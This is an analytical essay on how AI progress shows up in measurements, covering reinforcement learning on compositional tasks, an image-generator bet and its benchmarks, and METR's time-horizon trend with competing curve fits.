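After training a model on text, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes whatever led to a correct answer more likely. All-or-nothing scoring is then part of training, so it can stall learning for a while as well as make steady progress look flat on a graph.

In the simplest case, a model gives the right answer with probability p and a wrong one otherwise, and each update follows the slope of the expected reward. The success rate then changes as

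dp/dt = p² · (1 − p)²

When the success rate p is 0.1%, it barely rises at first. A model starting there takes about 1,000 of the formula's units of time to reach 10%, then only 27 more to reach 90%. A model that starts at 40% reaches 90% in about 15 units. Many training methods rescale the reward, which shortens the slow early period, but they still need successes to learn from. With eight attempts per problem and a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of problems will have no successful attempts.

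An experiment with invented string functions shows a similar contrast. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested models on applying four functions in a row to text, such as rotating it and then changing its case. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. Models first trained on worked examples of combinations started at about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to about 50% with half the token budget. The paper suggests that the worked examples help because correct attempts are otherwise rare.

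Several recent studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. They respond to *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, which introduced a test with 24 string functions. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), Yuan and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same 24 functions and added ten ways of connecting them. After models had trained on worked examples, reinforcement learning substantially improved their accuracy, at several levels of difficulty, on combinations that appeared in neither stage of training.

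*Select and Improve* got a different result with chains of arithmetic problems, where each answer feeds into the next problem. Reinforcement learning produced large gains on chains of three to five parts if the earlier training included two-part chains. Reinforcement learning on the same longer chains produced no gain if the earlier training included only separate problems, even though the model could do each part. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues and concludes that some examples of combination seem to be essential, at least in its setting.

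Training on separate skills has also given mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems, models often exceeded 69% accuracy on individual skills after reinforcement learning but failed in almost all cases when a problem required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, and that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

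The main exception among these studies is *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate moving objects. The training covered six separate skills, such as adding gravity or rotating the container, and a program earned a reward only if it passed every test. The pass rate jumped near training step 200. Afterwards the model could also combine skills it had practised only separately, which it had almost never managed before. It still failed on scenes that called for a different kind of solution.

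The paper attributes the difference from *OMEGA* to the kind of combination, since a programmer can often merge two pieces of simulation code, while a mathematics problem may require a new line of reasoning. The model had probably also seen a lot of code that joins separate functions during its original training. If so, it already knew a method for combining parts, and reinforcement learning gave it better parts to combine.

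### A new skill or a higher success rate

To tell whether training adds the ability to combine or makes an existing ability more reliable, researchers need to know how often the model succeeded beforehand. *Composition-RL* (2026) gives figures for models that had already had reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems. It compared them with models trained on pairs of problems, where the second problem uses the answer to the first. The test used chains of three:

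| Parameters | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

The gains are large, but all four models could already solve many chains without practice on pairs, so most of the improvement looks like greater reliability rather than a new ability.

The longer chains in *Select and Improve* are better evidence of a new ability, because the worked examples had only two parts. But the model may have solved some longer chains before reinforcement learning began. If it connected two parts correctly 30% of the time, it would have made all four connections in a five-part chain less than 1% of the time.

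Training that raises a model's success rate can also lead to solutions of a new form. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* tracked both the structure and the correctness of solutions to Countdown puzzles. What models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to structures that had not appeared in training. Models mastered solutions that split the work evenly between subtasks before long, lopsided ones, and they remained unreliable on some lopsided structures. The usual metric, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, would not reveal this pattern.

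These studies suggest that reinforcement learning usually strengthens and extends a combining ability that other training has already started to develop. Sampling a model many times before reinforcement learning, as Hu and colleagues did to detect rare successes, could therefore give some warning. A success rate of a few percent would suggest that a rapid rise is possible, and a rate of practically zero would suggest a long flat stretch. The second forecast can easily fail, though, because a developer can end the flat stretch by adding worked examples with just two parts.

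## The record of released image generators

Outsiders can't run such experiments on commercial systems, but they can give the same prompts to successive releases. One such series of tests on image generators began as a bet between a blogger and one of his readers.

### Five prompts over three years

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was trying out DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. When he asked for several objects in a particular arrangement, it drew most of the objects but mixed up what went where. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. A commenter called Vitor replied that the model had no internal picture of the world, and that solving the problem might be as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100 on five prompts:

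- a library scene in stained glass, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the bird has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space who is holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer holding a red basketball in a cathedral

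On 1 June 2025 they would make ten images per prompt with the best generator available. A prompt would pass if at least one of its ten images was right in every detail, and Alexander needed three prompts to pass. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, would settle disagreements.

In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander counted Google's Imagen as passing on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen did not produce images of people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that rates AI output, showed the images to ten of its raters. Nine accepted the best cat picture, but only five accepted the best llama, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Alexander then agreed to wait before declaring the bet won.

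Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, tested two newer generators in January 2024. Chen (2024) reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that the better one passed two prompts. The later results come from Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

| Date | Generator | Prompts passed | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Ten Surge AI raters (Alexander counted 3) |
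| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen, with five Surge AI raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander (another observer counted 4) |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

The rise looks steady partly because the graders changed. Alexander's own counts were 0, 3, 3 and 5, which would mean no progress for more than two years and then a sudden improvement.

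The first step is also doubtful. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, before the bet, but Alexander had no access to it. His zero in June therefore covers only the generators the public could use. Imagen's pictures also did not look clearly better to everyone. When Surge AI asked 20 raters to compare Imagen and DALL-E 2 directly, they preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on the other two.

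### The effect of a best-of-ten rule

If a generator gets a prompt right in a share p of its images, the chance that at least one of ten is right is

1 − (1 − p)^10

A generator that gets one image in 14 right therefore passes a prompt about half the time. It passes 10% of the time if 1% of its images are right, and 89% of the time if 20% are. Further improvement adds little. Requiring three passes makes the change sharper. If all five prompts are equally hard, the chance of winning the bet rises from 5% when 2% of images are right to 99% when 20% are.

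The bet required an exact match, which delays visible success, but counted the best of ten images, which brings it forward. The raven prompt has about seven parts, counting the style and the two positions. If the parts succeed independently, a generator that gets each one right 69% of the time will produce one fully correct image in 14. It would need to get each part right 98.5% of the time to produce a correct image on the first attempt nine times out of ten. Vitor later said that taking the best image had made the task too easy.

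Chen's counts of individual images show differences that the pass rule hides. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine images out of ten and the farmer in two, yet each prompt counted as one pass. It got none right on the other three prompts, although two of the astronaut images came close. A generator with a 10% success rate would still fail on all ten images about a third of the time, so these zeros are weak evidence that DALL-E 3 can't draw those scenes. Midjourney, the other generator in the test, failed on all 50 of its images.

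According to Alexander, the winning images of June 2025 were all first attempts. DALL-E 3 had been right in 11 of its 50 images, or 22%. Even if that rate had applied equally to every prompt, it would have produced five first-time successes only about once in 2,000 tries. A generator would have to be right in about 55% of its images to have even a 5% chance of five first-time successes. The change from two passes to five therefore understates the improvement, but there are no comparable results from the 17 months in between, so it is unclear whether the improvement was gradual.

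### The forecasts

Alexander's readers also forecast whether an image generator would win the bet during 2023, with Chen as the judge. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 forecasters gave a combined probability of 90% on the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022). Traders on a prediction market put the probability at 62% while they waited for Chen's verdict. Chen ruled that no generator had won, and the closest fell one prompt short.

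Most of these forecasters expected success too early, by about a year if Alexander's count for Imagen 3 is right. But part of their error was about how strictly the judge would grade. In *2023 prediction evaluations*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains why he bet "no" in February 2023, when the market stood at around 71%. Surge AI's response to the Imagen pictures suggested to him that Chen wanted people to be able to work out the prompt from the picture, which is a stricter test than whether the picture fits the prompt. Under Alexander's own grading, a generator had succeeded before the Metaculus question opened, so forecasters could have disagreed about the answer even if they had known exactly how good the generators would become.

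Both sides of the original bet misjudged the difficulty. Image generators took two and a half years or more to succeed, rather than the few months Alexander had expected, and they did so without the human-level AI that Vitor had thought necessary.

### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but denied that the result showed mastery of compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and developers can fix any known failure by adding suitable examples. Marcus found new failures in ChatGPT 4o within a few minutes. In one test, he asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and the model failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person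 had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

The contamination argument is hard to answer without access to the training data. But it can't explain every success, because Marcus also reports one on a prompt outside the bet, which called for a nightclub scene where a scientist holds a blue frisbee that has a red basketball on it. A person who looks for failures will find some whenever the success rate is below 100%, so a few counterexamples are weak evidence of how fast that rate is rising. Marcus predicts that failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

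Alexander had also asked ChatGPT 4o for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a given headline, while a raven with a key in its mouth sat on its shoulder. The generator got some of this wrong. This is close to a proper test of composition, because several of the parts come from prompts that the same generator had just passed. Alexander compared the problem to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. He expected the problem to go away when AI systems could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and then continue.

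### GenEval and its unreliable grader

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests image generators on 553 prompts, ranging from a single object to two objects of different colours. A program checks the objects in each picture and gives credit only if they match everything in the prompt. The best generator tested, IF-XL, scored 0.61 out of 1. No generator got more than 15% right when the prompt specified the position of one object relative to another, or more than 35% when it gave two objects different colours. Larger models did better on some tasks, but longer training did not always help. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that recent generators score about 0.90.

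The program's scores became less accurate as the generators improved. For *GenEval 2* (2025), Kamath, Chang and colleagues had three people judge each picture from eight generators released since 2022. The program scored Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of the oldest, at 45%, and the people scored it at 43%. The program scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the newest, at 75%, but the people scored it at 93%. The program had learned to recognise objects from ordinary photographs, and it mistook a correctly drawn toothbrush above a bus for a bird. In *EPIC* (2026), a newer AI model re-examined 227 pictures that the program had failed and judged 84% of them to be correct.

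Between those two generators, the automatic scores rose by 31 percentage points and the human scores by 51. Gemini's automatic score was lower than that of Qwen-Image, a generator from Alibaba, although people rated Gemini slightly higher. The human scores rose over several releases, by at most 19 points from one model in the series to the next. But they were already so close to 100% that GenEval could show little further progress.

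### Accuracy by number of parts

Kamath and colleagues' replacement has 800 prompts, with 100 at each level from three parts to ten. A part is an object, an attribute, a number or a relation, so "two metal toys" has three. Raters checked every part of a sample of pictures, and a prompt passed only if all its parts were right:

| Parts | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Independence baseline for Gemini |
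|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 46% | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| 4 | 8% | 34% | 46% | 58% | 51% |
| 5 | 0% | 12% | 40% | 42% | 43% |
| 6 | 0% | 14% | 34% | 36% | 36% |
| 7 | 0% | 4% | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| 8 | 0% | 2% | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| 9 | 0% | 2% | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 18% |

The last column assumes that each part succeeds independently 84.4% of the time, Gemini's average. All the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 pictures per level, so differences of ten points may be noise.

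Gemini matches the baseline up to six parts and then falls behind. The gap remains even after accounting for the larger share of numbers and relations in longer prompts, which are harder. Gemini got 99% of objects right but only 70% of numbers and positions. One ten-part prompt is for "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Multiplying Gemini's success rates for those kinds of part gives 22%, but it passed only 4% of ten-part prompts. Perhaps the parts interfere with one another in a crowded picture, as they did in Sethi and colleagues' experiments, where an unfamiliar position could also make the shape and size come out wrong.

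Marcus's stage prompt and Alexander's fox prompt each have at least ten parts. Judging by these figures, any 2025 generator was likely to fail on them, even one that did well on prompts as short as those in the bet.

From Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Gemini, the share of correct parts rose from 34% to 84%, while the share of fully correct prompts, averaged over all lengths, rose from 2.5% to 31%. The independence baseline predicts a rise in correct prompts from 0.7% to 36%, so the multiplicative hypothesis fits fairly well, although the real rise was less steep. Someone who tested only ten-part prompts would have seen almost no progress in three years and might be surprised by a rapid rise later, even though it could be predicted from results on shorter prompts.

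### GenOlympiad

Hu, Bell and Zheng made their test harder by tightening the requirements instead of adding objects. One of their 801 prompts is for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another is for a compass needle that points at the setting sun. Each picture must pass some easy checks before it can earn any credit. To count toward the strict score, it must then meet every hard requirement, while the relaxed score gives partial credit. Both scores are out of 100.

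| Generator | Strict | Relaxed | Helped to select the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 14.9 | No |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 | 15.8 | Yes |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 23.4 | Yes |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 | No |
| Nano Banana | 5.5 | 15.3 | No |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 | No |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 | Yes |

GPT-Image-1 is the generator in ChatGPT 4o that won the bet, and Nano Banana is Google's nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The strict and relaxed scores of the GPT-Image series rise in much the same pattern. The average prompt has only 2.2 hard requirements, so strict scoring can do little to create a jump here.

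The last column matters because Hu, Bell and Zheng discarded prompts that were too easy for five existing generators, which they acknowledge may lower those five generators' scores. The step from GPT-Image-1 to 1.5 may therefore be too small in the table, and the step from 2 to 2.5 too large. The same bias may contribute to the drop in score from Nano Banana Pro to the later Nano Banana 2, but Google also built Pro on its Gemini Pro model and Nano Banana 2 on the lighter Flash model.

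Scores for individual skills vary more between runs than overall scores do. When Hu, Bell and Zheng ran GPT-Image-2.5 a second time, its overall strict score fell only from 14.9 to 14.2, but its score for symbols such as circuits and sheet music fell from 20.5 to 13.5, and its score for tasks that require a hidden calculation rose from 6.5 to 10.4. A change of that size between two releases could easily be mistaken for progress on a particular skill.

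The difficulty of the prompts also affects which release looks like the big advance. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional raters scored pictures from 1 to 10 on how well they matched their prompts. GPT-Image-1 got 5.48, version 1.5 got 7.64 and version 2 got 8.96, so version 1.5 brought the larger gain. On GenOlympiad, version 1.5 brought almost no gain.

### Better results from the same image generator

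The largest improvement in the GPT-Image results came from rewriting the prompts, with no change to the image generator. When Hu, Bell and Zheng had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrite each prompt for GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 and the relaxed score from 29.6 to 48.9. At the series' average pace of about three points per release, the same strict gain would have taken between five and six more releases.

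Most of the improvement probably came from work that the language model did in advance. On tasks with a hidden calculation, the strict score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. If GPT-5.6 Sol works out which numbers the 23 dice should show, the image generator only has to draw them. On spatial tasks, where a description helps less, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 37.5 without an image generator by writing code to draw the picture, although the results were less attractive. A second rewriting model, PromptEnhancer, brought almost no gain.

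Rewriting a prompt can also help when there is nothing to calculate. Kamath and colleagues had an older language model expand the GenEval 2 prompts into detailed descriptions. The image generator Flux then got every part of the prompt right 30% of the time, up from 15%, while Gemini improved only from 31% to 32%. Flux could evidently draw many combinations that it had failed to draw from the short prompts, much like the small models in Park and colleagues' experiments.

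Checking and correcting pictures can also improve a finished generator's results. Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *UniEvo-VL*, briefly trained Qwen-Image-2.1 on criticism of its own pictures, which raised its GenEval 2 score from 13 to 40. A single round of correction after drawing then raised it to 50 with no further training. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports 84.3 for a system that plans, draws and edits in several steps, roughly as Alexander had imagined. Gemini had scored 44.6 on the same measure ten months earlier. The measure is the geometric mean of the estimated probabilities that each part of a picture is right, not the percentage of prompts passed, so a ten-part picture with nine certain parts and one at 0.1% still scores 50. The newer system may also have used a better image generator, so editing may not account for the whole difference.

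A forecast based on scale assumes that people use a model the same way while its size or training changes. A better prompt rewriter or an editing loop can raise the scores of every model on the curve at once, including models that already exist. Scores from before the change then understate what those models could do, and a curve fitted to them will predict success too late. Users may see a sudden jump even if the language model behind it had been improving steadily.

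Forecasters can partly allow for this by stating whether they mean the image generator alone or the whole system, and by extrapolating the components separately. They could also run old generators with new rewriters. If GPT-Image-1 gained as much from GPT-5.6 Sol as GPT-Image-2.5 did, most of the improvement would be due to the language model. If it gained little, the later image generators must have acquired an ability that makes rewriting effective, such as following long and exact instructions. The published record may already include some of the effect of rewriting, because developers of recent generators commonly expand prompts before generating images, as Kamath and colleagues note.

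## The record of released language models and agents

Outsiders can compare successive released language models, but as with image generators, they can't see everything that changed between releases. The record for language models covers a much wider range of tasks than the one for image generators, from questions that require combining two facts to software projects that would take a person a week.

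### Early tests of combining skills

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on questions that combine two facts, such as the calling code of the country where a celebrity was born, and on each fact separately. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, out of those for which it gets both separate facts right. Larger models got more of the separate facts right, but the gap stayed at about 40%. Multiplying the scores for the separate facts would therefore have overestimated the combined score by about two-thirds, for large models as well as small ones. The gap narrowed when models wrote out the intermediate step, which fits the training experiments in which networks had learned both facts but could not combine them without writing out that step.

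Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, got a more encouraging result. Their models had to translate sentences into formal commands or database queries, with up to ten worked examples in the prompt. Sometimes the examples came from the same part of the data set as the test sentence, and sometimes from a part that combined the same words differently. The researchers then calculated

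relative gap = (familiar accuracy − new accuracy) ÷ familiar accuracy

On GeoQuery, a set of database questions, this gap shrank with model size in all four model families. On SCAN and a third data set, only OpenAI's Codex models got more than 1% right. The larger Codex model averaged about 16% on new SCAN combinations and the smaller one about 2%. The larger model was also more accurate on familiar combinations, so both models lost a similar proportion of their accuracy on new ones.

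Exact-match scoring can also shrink the relative gap by itself. Suppose a query has ten parts, and a model makes twice as many errors per part when the combination is new. With error rates of 5% and 10%, it gets 60% of familiar queries and 35% of new ones right, a relative gap of 42%. If the error rates fall to 1% and 2%, the scores rise to 90% and 82%, and the gap shrinks to 10%, even though the model still makes twice as many errors on new combinations.

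*Skill-Mix* (2023), by Yu, Kaur and colleagues, tested Arora and Goyal's idea that models learn to combine growing numbers of skills. The model must write a short text on a given topic that shows several skills, such as using a metaphor, drawn at random from a list. A list of 100 skills contains about 75 million groups of five, so most groups are unlikely to have appeared together in training. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which suggested to Yu and colleagues that it was producing combinations it had never seen. Other language models helped grade the texts, so the scores depend partly on how well those models recognise each skill.

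### Long tasks as chains of steps

A long task is also a combination, because an AI agent (a model that uses tools and acts over many steps) has to get most of the steps right and keep them consistent with one another. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed measuring this ability by an agent's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

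METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Agents then attempt the same task, usually six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits the curve

log-odds of success = α − β · log₂ t

where t is the human time and α and β come from the fit. The log-odds are zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, if a model has a two-hour horizon and each doubling of task length halves its odds, it will complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon will be 30 minutes.

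The horizon measures a task's difficulty, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people. Repetition doesn't make a task longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many people could split them up. A more typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

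Steady improvement on single steps can make the horizon grow exponentially. If an agent gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it has an even chance of completing a chain of ln 0.5 ÷ ln q steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 277 at 99.75%. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of the chain, even though accuracy rises by less each time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) credits this argument to Sinha and colleagues.

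Models' failures are less random than task length alone would predict. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined METR's data on models that attempted the same task several times. In 83% of cases, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if each attempt had succeeded independently at the rate predicted from the task's length. METR gives a similar example for GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon can therefore rise smoothly while individual tasks switch from reliable failure to reliable success.

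### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's first estimate was that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The growth rate turned out to depend on both the tasks and the starting date:

| Task set | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
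|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Enlarged | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Enlarged | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

On the enlarged set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

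Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results again, with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. This is about twice as fast as the original seven-month trend but slower than the 89-day doubling time in the table, so the successive estimates don't show a steady acceleration.

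The growth rate is more certain than the horizon of any particular model. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

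The human times are another source of error. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the enlarged set that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

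This difference arises because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, while an error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR's estimates for 16-hour tasks were double the true times but its times for one-hour tasks were right, an apparent growth of four doublings would really be three. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks, which could make the error grow with task length.

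None of these steps is close to a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 5 hours and 20 minutes on the enlarged task set. On a logarithmic scale, the increase to Opus 4.6's 12 hours equals about seven and a half months of progress at the original rate, so Opus 4.6 was about five months ahead of the trend. A discontinuity of ten years would require the horizon to grow about 400,000-fold in one step. When progress is this fast, a release could be very surprising and still fall far below AI Impacts' threshold.

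A change in training methods did not produce a large jump in the horizon either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Developers did expand reinforcement learning, and several trained models much larger than GPT-4, but the doubling time only shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025.

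### Work that needs judgement

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a program to mark the results. The November update added some tasks that need more judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

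Models still improved. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas all models had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to fit a growth curve, so it is unclear whether judgement started lower and is improving at a similar rate, or is improving more slowly. Slower improvement would make sense if much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which is harder to use when no program can check the answer.

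### One exponential or two S-curves

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit levelling-off as well as continued exponential growth. An S-curve rises faster and faster up to a turning point and then flattens. When they fitted one to the horizons of 15 leading models, the turning point fell on 6 June 2025.

They also proposed a model with two S-curves:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

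Here "base" is the ability of a model without special training in reasoning, and "reasoning" is the improvement from training it to work through a problem before answering. Both follow S-curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted turning points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

Several S-curves multiplied together can look like one exponential, because a new technology takes off as an older one flattens. In the simplest version of the theory, the growth rate of the logarithm is roughly the number of technologies that have not yet flattened. Growth therefore slows over time unless a new technology arrives. A forecaster who extends the exponential implicitly assumes further breakthroughs.

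Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-curve model and 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in the horizon itself, so the few models with the longest horizons dominate the result. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early models equal weight. The two-curve model also has more adjustable constants. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they meant to show that existing forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

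Later models have passed the ceiling implied by a single S-curve, which levels off at twice its height at the turning point. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August. A turning point between the two implies a ceiling of three to five hours, far below the week's work that later models can finish.

The two-curve forecast roughly matched METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened, so the November results count against it as well. METR's original trend, which doubled every seven months, was also too low. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025, it gives about ten and a half hours a year later. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but a working week is nearly four times as long. Growth could still level off later. METR points out that the early part of an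 S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### When equal multiples are unequal gains

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. On all 12 of their measures, their version predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method did.

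One analysis found that tasks get harder for models as the time they take humans increases, over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon (the length of tasks it can complete) from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model's limit falls in the flat region, a small improvement can extend its horizon a lot, because many tasks of different lengths come within reach at about the same time. A jump in the horizon there could be due to the choice of tasks.

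This doesn't remove the exponential trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability on its own scale, without converting it to human time, the points almost matched METR's original graph. But they warn that difficulty may level off or rise steeply in places as tasks get longer. If tasks of 40 to 100 hours were about equally hard for an AI, for example, the horizon could jump across that range with no sudden change in the model.

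### Horizons on companies' own work

Models do much worse on AI companies' internal tasks than METR's graph might suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google published on these tasks. Faisal gives the 80% horizons from this data as about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. When Naam converted the same models' scores on a broad index of AI benchmarks into METR's units, the horizons were about 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

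Some of this contrast with a working week arises because the working week is a 50% horizon, while the shorter figure uses an 80% threshold. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, around ten times the 80% figure. If failures came only from random errors at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% one. Something other than task length must therefore strongly affect success, and the kind of task is an obvious candidate. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but at 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

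Critics gave Naam three main replies: the index may be a poor basis for the conversion, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could lower an 80% horizon sharply. If 15% of tasks can't be done, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% can't be done, it has no 80% horizon.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated horizons did. A constant share of impossible tasks would not explain this, since it would lower the horizon at both dates. But the tasks may have become harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's agents were handling increasingly complex work. If employees give better models harder tasks, the measured horizon will understate the improvement.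 Four months is also a short period for estimating a growth rate.

METR had already warned that its tasks are much cleaner than real work. They need no knowledge of earlier conversations or of an existing code base, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it. Real jobs may add requirements that METR's tasks leave out, such as understanding what a colleague wants. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index Naam used. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

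### A possible break in the overall trend

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. It can include far more kinds of test than the time horizon, but its units have no everyday meaning. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score varies by subject, with 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

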